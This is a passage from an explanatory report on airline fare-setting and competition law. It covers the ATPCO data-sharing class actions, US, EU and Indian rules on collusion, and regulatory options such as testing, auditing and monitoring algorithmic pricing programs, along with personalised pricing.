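Passengers now claim that ATPCO has rebuilt the kind of information exchange that those decrees restricted. Levine (2026) describes two proposed class actions in *Airlines Sued Over Shared Fare Data Through ATPCO*. In *Brown*, filed in Virginia on November 3, the defendants are ATPCO, its data firm 3Victors, American, Delta, Southwest, Alaska and JetBlue. *Ward*, filed in Seattle the next day, adds United and Hawaiian. The plaintiffs in both cases accuse the defendants of violating Section 1 and seek triple damages and an order ending the exchange.

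When Levine wrote on November 7, the defendants had not answered either complaint, and no judge had ruled on the claims or approved a class. The account below is therefore the passengers' own.

The passengers' complaint is about shopping data, which record what travellers search for and which fares each airline offers them, including prices it creates for one search and never publishes. They do not object to airlines watching each other's published fares. In July 2023, they say, ATPCO announced a cloud service in which airlines could analyse their "collective shopping insights". ATPCO bought 3Victors that December. A 3Victors database called Iris pools data directly from the airlines' systems, and the passengers quote the firm as telling airlines that "the more you contribute, the more you receive".

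Another tool, PriceEye, allegedly flags fares that differ from rivals' and ranks the differences by their effect on revenue. Richards (2026), in *United and Southwest among airlines facing class action over alleged fare sharing*, reports the claim that PriceEye can alert an airline within hours when a rival undercuts it. A third tool, DemandView, shows where searches are rising before they turn into bookings.

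Speed could matter because an airline gains less from undercutting a rival that retaliates sooner. In the earlier example of two airlines that split a monopoly profit of $100,000 a month, an airline that undercuts its rival gains an extra $50,000 if the rival takes a month to notice. If the rival notices within a day, the gain is less than $1,700. But rivals could already see cuts in published fares within hours. The shared data would matter mainly for private offers, which an airline might otherwise use to win customers without provoking a response.

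An agreement to exchange information can violate Section 1 even if the firms never agree on a price, which avoids some of the difficulty of proving a price-fixing agreement. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court condemned an arrangement in which makers of cardboard boxes gave each other their latest prices for particular customers on request. Courts generally judge such exchanges under the rule of reason, considering how few sellers there are, how recent and detailed the data are, and whether customers can see the data too. If an airline has a contract to supply data to 3Victors in return for its rivals' data, the passengers may have little trouble proving that it agreed to the exchange. It would be harder to show that the exchange raised fares.

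They also have to show which airlines took part. According to Richards, the evidence in *Ward* includes a PriceEye deal with Alaska, airline logos on 3Victors' website, and airline pricing staff who spoke at ATPCO's 2026 conference. Hagens Berman's *Airline Pricing Information-Exchange* (2026), a web page by the law firm that filed the suit, names American, Alaska and JetBlue as publicly identified 3Victors customers. It also says that airlines carrying roughly 80% of US domestic passengers sit on ATPCO's board or use its pricing tools. That figure may overstate participation, because an airline can sit on the board without contributing shopping data. A logo or a conference talk is weaker evidence than a contract or a record of data transfers. The passengers could obtain those documents only if the case proceeds.

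The evidence on fares is weaker still. The passengers in *Brown* calculate that one-way fares on 693 US routes averaged about $199 in early 2022 and about $260 four years later, a rise of 30.7%. But the comparison starts more than a year before the alleged exchange began, when the pandemic was still reducing travel, and prices in general rose over the same four years. A better test would compare fares on routes where all the airlines shared data with fares on similar routes where at least one did not, as Assad and colleagues did with pricing software at German petrol stations.

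In *Ward*, the passengers link a sharp rise in fares in 2026 to the exchange, which they say first had all its features that year. They cite Delta's chief executive, who described a 20% price increase that met limited resistance from travellers. Delta's earnings call was on October 9, only four days after DemandView launched, so that tool can have contributed little to the increase. They also cite United's chief executive, who said that fares did not fall when fuel prices did. That can also happen under competition, because an airline that expects to fill its planes gains nothing from lowering fares, whatever it pays for fuel.

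Steve Berman, a lawyer for the passengers in *Ward*, estimated in a radio interview that 10% to 20% of a $500 return fare, or $50 to $100, might be due to the exchange, according to MyNorthwest's *‘We’re estimating between 10 and 20%’* (2026). He has an interest in giving a high figure.

The simulations help only a little in judging the claims. When Friedrich and colleagues hid from each airline how many seats its rival had left, fares hardly changed, which suggests that programs may not need private data to keep fares up. But in their simulation every customer saw the same fare, and each airline learned its rival's latest fare immediately. They did not test private offers, the situation that matters most in these suits.

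### Separate programs with no contact

Suppose each airline trains its own program on its own profit, reads only its rival's public fares and never discusses pricing with anyone outside the company. If both programs learn to keep fares above the competitive level, nothing the airlines did looks like an agreement. No vendor serves as a hub, and the airlines exchange no private data. If people responded to each other's fares as the programs do, their conduct would be conscious parallelism, and no US court has treated software more strictly. Modi argues that the agreement requirement makes algorithmic collusion especially hard to prosecute, because computers can adjust to each other without anyone promising anything.

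The programs in Friedrich and colleagues' simulation raised fares gradually at the start of each flight's booking period, which the researchers interpret as signalling. But every fare was on sale to customers, so a program that raised its fare too soon lost bookings. The 1994 decree left airlines free to raise fares this way. Calvano and colleagues' programs would also be hard to prosecute, even if their price cuts were punishments, because a firm may lawfully answer a rival's price cut with one of its own.

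A learning program's behavior could more closely resemble the 1992 case if it found a way to signal without losing revenue. For example, it might post a high fare for a few seconds in the middle of the night, when almost nobody books, and raise the daytime fare only if the rival's program responded. The Department of Justice could compare this to a fare that was not yet on sale, but it would still have to show that the airlines had agreed. The pricing staff in 1992 knew what their filings were for, whereas the program's developers might never have intended such a signal or known about it.

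Whether such pricing breaks the law could also depend on what people do around the programs. If managers at both airlines notice that their programs are keeping fares high and independently leave them running, the managers are probably within the law. If they promise each other not to change the settings, they have an agreement. A consultant who tells each airline that its rival has made such a promise could become the hub of a conspiracy. Investigators would therefore want to see emails and contracts as well as the code.

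### Europe and India

Article 101 of the European Union's founding treaty bans "concerted practices" as well as anticompetitive agreements. In a 1972 case about dye makers, the EU's Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination that falls short of an agreement but knowingly replaces the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Firms may adapt intelligently to what their rivals do, but they may not make contact, directly or indirectly, in a way that reduces uncertainty about their future conduct. The court has held that a single exchange of information can be enough to break this rule, and it presumes that firms that stay in the market use what they learned.

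In *Eturas* (2016), the court applied this to travel agencies in Lithuania that used the same online booking system. The system's administrator sent them a message announcing a 3% cap on discounts and then built the cap into the software. The court held that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part, even if it never replied, unless it had publicly distanced itself, reported the cap to the authorities or shown in some other way that it had not gone along. But regulators could not assume that an agency had read the message merely because the administrator had sent it.

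The European rule therefore makes it easier to act against shared software and exchanges of private data, because silence can count as participation. It is much less useful against independent programs, since adapting to a rival's public prices does not count as contact. In a 1993 case about wood pulp producers, the court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. If two programs each learned from their own profits, that learning would be another plausible explanation for their parallel prices.

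India's Competition Act of 2002 defines an agreement broadly, as any arrangement, understanding or action in concert, including informal and unwritten ones. In 2021 the Competition Commission of India nevertheless closed an investigation into alleged collusion between Indian airlines for lack of evidence that they had coordinated their fares. Sharma (2026), in *Coded Collusion*, calls the problem a "structural failure of competition law", in which airlines' algorithms converge without conspiring. The Act's broad definition is little help here, because the programs can arrive at similar fares without acting in concert.

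## What could regulators do about high fares that no agreement explains?

The US Department of Transportation can act against unfair competition by airlines without proving that they agreed on anything. This power is the closest US law comes to a remedy when separate programs learn to keep fares high, though it may not cover that case. Other proposals include banning the sharing of rivals' data, testing pricing programs before airlines use them, monitoring fares for joint increases, and changing how the programs learn.

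Rules on shared data would stop an arrangement like Gu's, in which one controller saw both airlines' bookings, but they would not apply to separate programs that read only public fares. Tests could cover both cases, but most of them require an estimate of what competitive fares would be.

### The Transportation Department's power over unfair competition

Section 41712 of Title 49 of the US Code lets the Department of Transportation investigate whether an airline or ticket agent has used an "unfair method of competition", order it to stop and impose a fine. Congress modelled the section on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, as Cozen O'Connor's *Air Travel Offers and the U.S. Department of Transportation* explains. Section 5 is the general ban on unfair competition that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces in most other industries.

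The power dates from 1938, and Congress kept it when it deregulated fares in 1978. Regulators can use it without proving intent. The Supreme Court held that they could make North American Airlines change its name to avoid confusion with American Airlines, without finding that the company had meant to mislead anyone. That could help with fares set by learning programs, whose developers may never have intended to raise them.

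Regulators have used the power on airline software before. In the 1980s, American and United owned computer systems that travel agents used to book flights, and competitors complained that the systems listed the owners' flights first. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then held the power, banned this practice. The Board was also concerned that the owners could see their rivals' confidential data. A federal appeals court upheld the rules in 1985.

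Modi wants the department to publish guidance on when it will investigate an airline's pricing algorithm. It would investigate if another airline in the same or a related market used the same algorithm, or if the algorithm's developer did business with such an airline. The department would then examine whether the algorithm was likely to use competitors' nonpublic data or to have been trained on it.

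Gu's controller meets both parts of this test. Two airlines that had each built their own program would meet neither part, however high their fares. Much of the industry would also meet the first part, because vendors such as Amadeus and Sabre serve many competing airlines, so regulators would spend most of their effort checking the data.

Could the department go further and treat the independent programs' pricing as unfair in itself? Modi notes that the FTC has said Section 5 covers "practices that facilitate tacit coordination". But in 1984 a federal appeals court overturned an FTC order against du Pont and Ethyl, two makers of petrol additives. The FTC had argued that practices such as early notice of price increases helped the two firms avoid competing on price, even without an agreement. The court wanted evidence that the firms had meant to weaken competition or had no legitimate business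 reason for the practices.

An airline can reply that it uses its program to forecast demand and fill its planes. The department would have a better case if a program had a feature that served neither purpose, or if internal emails showed that managers chose it to soften competition.

The department would also have to show harm. Under a 2020 rule, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The rule does not define unfair methods of competition, but Modi expects the department to apply it to pricing algorithms too. The department would then need to estimate how far fares exceeded the competitive level and what passengers gained from the software in other ways.

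Modi recommends guidance because it is unclear whether the department can issue binding rules under section 41712. In April 2024 the department issued a rule requiring airlines to disclose baggage and other fees, and the trade group Airlines for America sued. A panel of the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals first doubted that the section allowed binding rules, then decided in January 2025 that it did. The full court threw out that opinion, and in February 2026 it struck down the fee rule because the department had not let the public comment on an important study. It did not decide whether section 41712 allows binding rules. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

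Guidance avoids that fight but isn't binding. In 1998 the department proposed guidance against large airlines that slashed fares to drive new competitors out of their hubs, then withdrew it after an expensive lobbying campaign by the industry. Modi argues that both parties in Congress now favour protecting passengers, but in 2025 the department asked for suggestions on how to reduce its regulations and dropped a lawsuit against Southwest over chronically late flights.

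### Reporting shared programs in advance

Modi would add a reporting system under section 41309, which lets airlines submit cooperative agreements to the department for approval. An airline that planned to use a pricing algorithm shared with competitors would explain how it kept their data separate. Some agreements among members of the International Air Transport Association already require such a filing.

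The section covers agreements between airlines, so an ordinary contract between one airline and a software company may fall outside it. Approval can also bring immunity from antitrust law, which could leave passengers worse off if the department misjudged the software. Modi answers that the department can refuse any agreement that substantially reduces competition, unless the agreement meets a serious transport need that less harmful arrangements could not meet. Airlines that use independent programs would have no agreement to file.

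### Laws on shared algorithms

Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act in January 2024. The bill would make it illegal to use or distribute a pricing algorithm that "uses, incorporates, or was trained with nonpublic competitor data", even if the data were anonymous. The FTC and the Department of Justice could demand a report on a program's data and pricing rules. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and Klobuchar reintroduced it in 2025. Modi found that no such bill had made meaningful progress. The 2025 bill will also lapse unless it passes by early January 2027.

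The bill would cover Gu's controller, which trained on both airlines' bookings. It would technically also cover the independent programs in Friedrich and colleagues' main experiment, because each could see how many seats its rival had left. But hiding that number hardly changed the result, so the airlines could comply with the law and charge almost the same fares.

A California law in force since January 1, 2026 covers any "common pricing algorithm", a program that two or more firms use and that draws on competitor data, even public data, to recommend or influence a price. The law bans such a program only when firms use it as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or when someone coerces a firm into adopting the recommended price. Two airlines with separate programs and no contact would not violate it.

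New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, requires a firm to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. It does not address collusion. Another 2025 New York law restricts shared pricing software, but only for residential rents.

Neither state is likely to be able to enforce its law against airlines' fares, because the 1978 deregulation act prevents states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. The Supreme Court has applied this ban even to state rules on fare advertising. States can therefore do little about high fares if federal regulators don't act.

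### Hiding rivals' public fares

A stricter rule would stop programs from reading rivals' public fares as well. The economist Alexander MacKay and the law professor Samuel Weinstein have proposed such limits. Without access to those fares, a program could not immediately punish a rival's price cut, so the rule would at least apply to independent learners. It would restrict a shared controller only if regulators treated each airline's fares as rival data when the controller priced the other's flights.

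The evidence for hiding rivals' prices from pricing programs is poor. Doing so made little difference in Schlechtinger and colleagues' simulation. In the models of Baek and colleagues and of Wu and Zeevi, ignoring rivals could itself push prices up.

The rule would also prevent useful reactions. In the earlier dynamic pricing example, an airline's software lowered its fare from $220 to $180 after a rival's cut. Without data on the cut, it would have kept the fare at $220 until it detected a drop in bookings.

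### Testing a program before it sells tickets

In 2018 Joseph Harrington, the economist who modelled pricing vendors, proposed that competition law prohibit types of pricing program that tend to produce collusive prices. Researchers would identify these types by running programs in simulated markets.

A regulator could first build a simulated airline route from real booking data, as Hortaçsu, Oery and Williams did for 58 routes, and calculate the competitive and joint-monopoly benchmarks. It would then train the pricing program against a copy of itself and against other vendors' programs, and measure fares, profits and passenger numbers. Finally, it would freeze the program and train a new one against it to see whether undercutting it is profitable.

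This test could detect either independent learners or a shared controller, provided that the simulated airlines can undercut each other. It would provide no information about either in a market like Gu's, where the two benchmarks are equal on an average flight.

When seats are scarce, small errors in the competitive benchmark can change the index substantially. In Friedrich and colleagues' market, where joint monopoly profit was only 11% above competitive profit, the deep Q-learning pairs had an index of 0.23. That would fall to about 0.05 if the regulator overestimated competitive profit by 2%, and rise to about 0.35 if it underestimated it by 2%. Regulators could rarely estimate competitive profit that closely on a real route, because demand is uncertain.

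A program can also fail the test without harming anyone, like the simple pricing rules that left both airlines and passengers better off in one version of the 58-route study. A regulator should therefore look at fares and passenger numbers as well as profit.

Vendors could object that a simulation cannot predict how a program will behave against real rivals, especially if it keeps learning. Testing a program against copies of itself may exaggerate the danger, since Calvano and colleagues' programs colluded much less when first paired with unfamiliar opponents. But collusion rose as the new pairs kept learning, so a single test against unfamiliar programs may understate the danger. The regulator would have to repeat its tests after the program went into use.

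An audit of real sales could complement the simulation. In 2024 Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed one that does not need a competitive benchmark. The auditor uses a seller's own records to estimate how much more it could have earned by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. That amount is close to zero for a seller that competes well, but large for one that keeps its price high instead of undercutting, whether it held back for fear of retaliation or never learned that undercutting pays. It is also large for an airline whose fares a joint controller keeps high.

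For a flight, the auditor would also have to account for seats that the airline could have sold later. Modest collusion, like that of Friedrich and colleagues' deep Q-learning pairs, would be hard to detect because an airline would have gained little by undercutting its rival. The gain from undercutting is much larger near the monopoly fare, so the audit would work best where collusion costs passengers most.

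### Watching for fares that rise together

Regulators could also monitor the market with software that searches for fares that rise in small steps early in a flight's booking period, as they did with Friedrich and colleagues' deep Q-learning programs. But the search would miss the more collusive PPO programs, which started with high fares.

Regulators would do better to compare successive departures at the same stage of booking, such as the fare 60 days before every Tuesday morning flight over a year or two. This could reveal fares rising together, as they did during training with both methods, or doing so after a delay, as at German petrol stations. However, if airlines trained their programs in a simulator, most of the rise could happen before the first real sale, and regulators would see at most a sudden jump.

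Regulators would need daily records of the fares on sale and the seats left on each flight, which the government's ticket survey does not provide. Published fares alone are not enough, because any airline or shared controller can raise the average fare by closing cheap fare classes early.

Fares also rise together when fuel gets more expensive or more people want to travel. Comparing similar routes can separate these causes from the effect of software, but only if regulators know which airlines use which programs. Assad and colleagues had to guess which German petrol stations used pricing software from changes in their pricing. Airlines could report when they start using a new pricing program on a route, at little cost to themselves.

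This kind of monitoring could detect both independent learners and a shared controller. It would not prove that an airline had broken the law in either case, and regulators would still need a remedy to impose.

### Changing how the programs learn

Donald Turner's objection to court orders against tacit collusion is weaker here, because an order to change a program can be specific. A regulator could require a developer to train the program on many simulated flights in parallel, which kept PPO's fares close to the competitive level in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment. It could also require the program to keep trying different fares, since prices in Wu and Zeevi's model become competitive if sellers never stop experimenting.

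An airline can experiment with fares at little cost. In the earlier dynamic pricing example, the expected gain per search was $48 at the best fare and $40 at the fares just above and below it. An airline that tried one of those two neighboring fares on one search in 20 would give up less than 1% of its expected gain.

Another remedy, making pricing programs put less weight on future profit, looks promising in simpler markets but would damage airlines' revenue management. Calvano and colleagues' programs colluded far less when future profit counted for little. But an airline's program that counted only revenue from the next sale would keep the cheap class open until departure and hold no seats for late business customers.

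No single setting is reliable in every market. PPO was more collusive than deep Q-learning in the airline simulation but less so in Deng and colleagues' study. A regulator would do better to require a result and let the developer find the settings that achieve it, so redesign depends on testing. Redesign also works only for independent learners. If a shared controller is designed to maximise two airlines' combined revenue, better training will make it better at that, so the regulator would have to split it into separate programs.

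### What passengers could lose

Better pricing software can fill seats that would otherwise fly empty. In Gu's main market, the learning program filled planes that EMSR-b left 18% empty. A regulator that discouraged such programs could save some passengers a few dollars but deprive others of a cheap flight. In Friedrich and colleagues' market, the average profit gains correspond to roughly $3 to $7 on a $169 ticket.

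In the 58-route study, total welfare was higher when airlines had to set one fare per flight and keep it, although early, price-sensitive customers did worse. A rule limiting how often fares could change might therefore benefit business travellers but harm holidaymakers.

Even a ban on sharing private data could backfire if Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol are right that sharing occupancy data makes firms compete harder. That finding does not justify sharing future fares or private offers, which would help an airline spot a rival's discount.

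Because the harm and the benefits are both so uncertain, regulators should begin with measures that don't interfere with fares: reports on which programs airlines use, records that an auditor can check, and tests on simulated routes. They should order an airline to change its program only if an audit shows that the airline has been passing up large gains from undercutting its rival.

### Personalised pricing is a separate problem

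Current US action on airline pricing mostly concerns personalised pricing, rather than high fares that no agreement explains. Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, uses data about a customer to set that customer's price. The Sling explains that two people searching for the same flight at the same time might see different fares because of their estimated income, browsing history or device.

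A ban on personalised pricing would not cover independent learners or a shared controller unless they also used personal data. Two airlines' programs would not need such data if they learned to charge everyone $193 for a seat that would cost $169 under competition. Personalised pricing is a separate problem because one airline could do it without a rival's help, for example by charging a holidaymaker $169 and someone whose searches suggest a family emergency $230.

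The issue drew attention after a JetBlue customer complained that the fare to a funeral had jumped by $230. JetBlue replied with tips on reducing the data it collects, then deleted the reply and said an employee had misspoken, according to the National Consumers League's *NCL Urges DOT Investigate Airline Pricing*. The league and six other groups asked the Department of Transportation to investigate. In June 2026 the department called the issue one of "critical importance" but did not confirm an investigation. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) later asked eight airlines about personal data.

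Airlines for America supports a ban on surveillance pricing. Its chief executive, Chris Sununu, told a House hearing in June 2026 that none of its members practise it (Maharishi 2026, *Airline Lobby Backs Ban on Surveillance Pricing*). If that is true, a ban would not require them to change their pricing and would still allow ordinary dynamic pricing. The ban's effect would depend largely on how the law defined personal data. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that a search can include a frequent-flyer number, which contains no name but still identifies one traveller and can affect the fares an airline offers.

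A ban on personalized fares could make collusion slightly easier. Discounts offered to individual customers are hard for a rival to detect, and therefore hard to punish. If an airline had to offer every customer the same fare, its rival's software could detect any cut.

On October 28, 2026, the FTC ordered Delta, United, JetBlue and six companies outside the airline industry to explain whether and how they use personal data to set prices. They have 45 days from receiving the orders, so answers are due in mid-December at the earliest. The FTC can go to court to compel answers, according to *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing* (Wenk, 2026). The orders are part of a study, and the FTC has not accused any of the companies of wrongdoing.

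The FTC can question airlines in this way even though it cannot enforce its ban on unfair competition against them. Section 5, as printed in the U.S. Code (2012), excludes air carriers from the FTC's powers over both unfair competition and unfair or deceptive practices. But the power to demand information for a study comes from Section 6(b), which has its own list of exemptions in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*. That list covers banks, similar lenders and common carriers regulated under certain other transport and communications laws, but it does not name air carriers, which come under a different part of the code.

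The FTC can therefore study the airlines, publish its findings, recommend new laws and share confidential answers with other federal law enforcement agencies. It would have to leave any case against an airline for unfair or deceptive pricing to the Department of Transportation. The same limit applies to a policy the FTC proposed in August 2026. According to a letter to the FTC from members of the House Oversight Committee (2026), a company may break the law under this policy if it does not disclose that it uses personal data to set a price and customers reasonably expect the price not to depend on such data. The FTC does not claim the power to ban personalised pricing outright, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

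The exemption does not protect companies that only sell software to airlines, as Modi notes. The FTC could bring an unfair-competition case against a vendor that pooled rival airlines' private data, but its current study is unlikely to find such a vendor. The FTC chose to send its orders to sellers this time, after complaining that it had learned nothing about actual pricing decisions from its 2024 study of pricing consultancies. The orders cover outside suppliers and the effects on prices, according to Airways Magazine, but only for pricing methods that use personal information. Delta and JetBlue deny using personal data to set individual fares, so they may have little to report about how their software responds to rivals.
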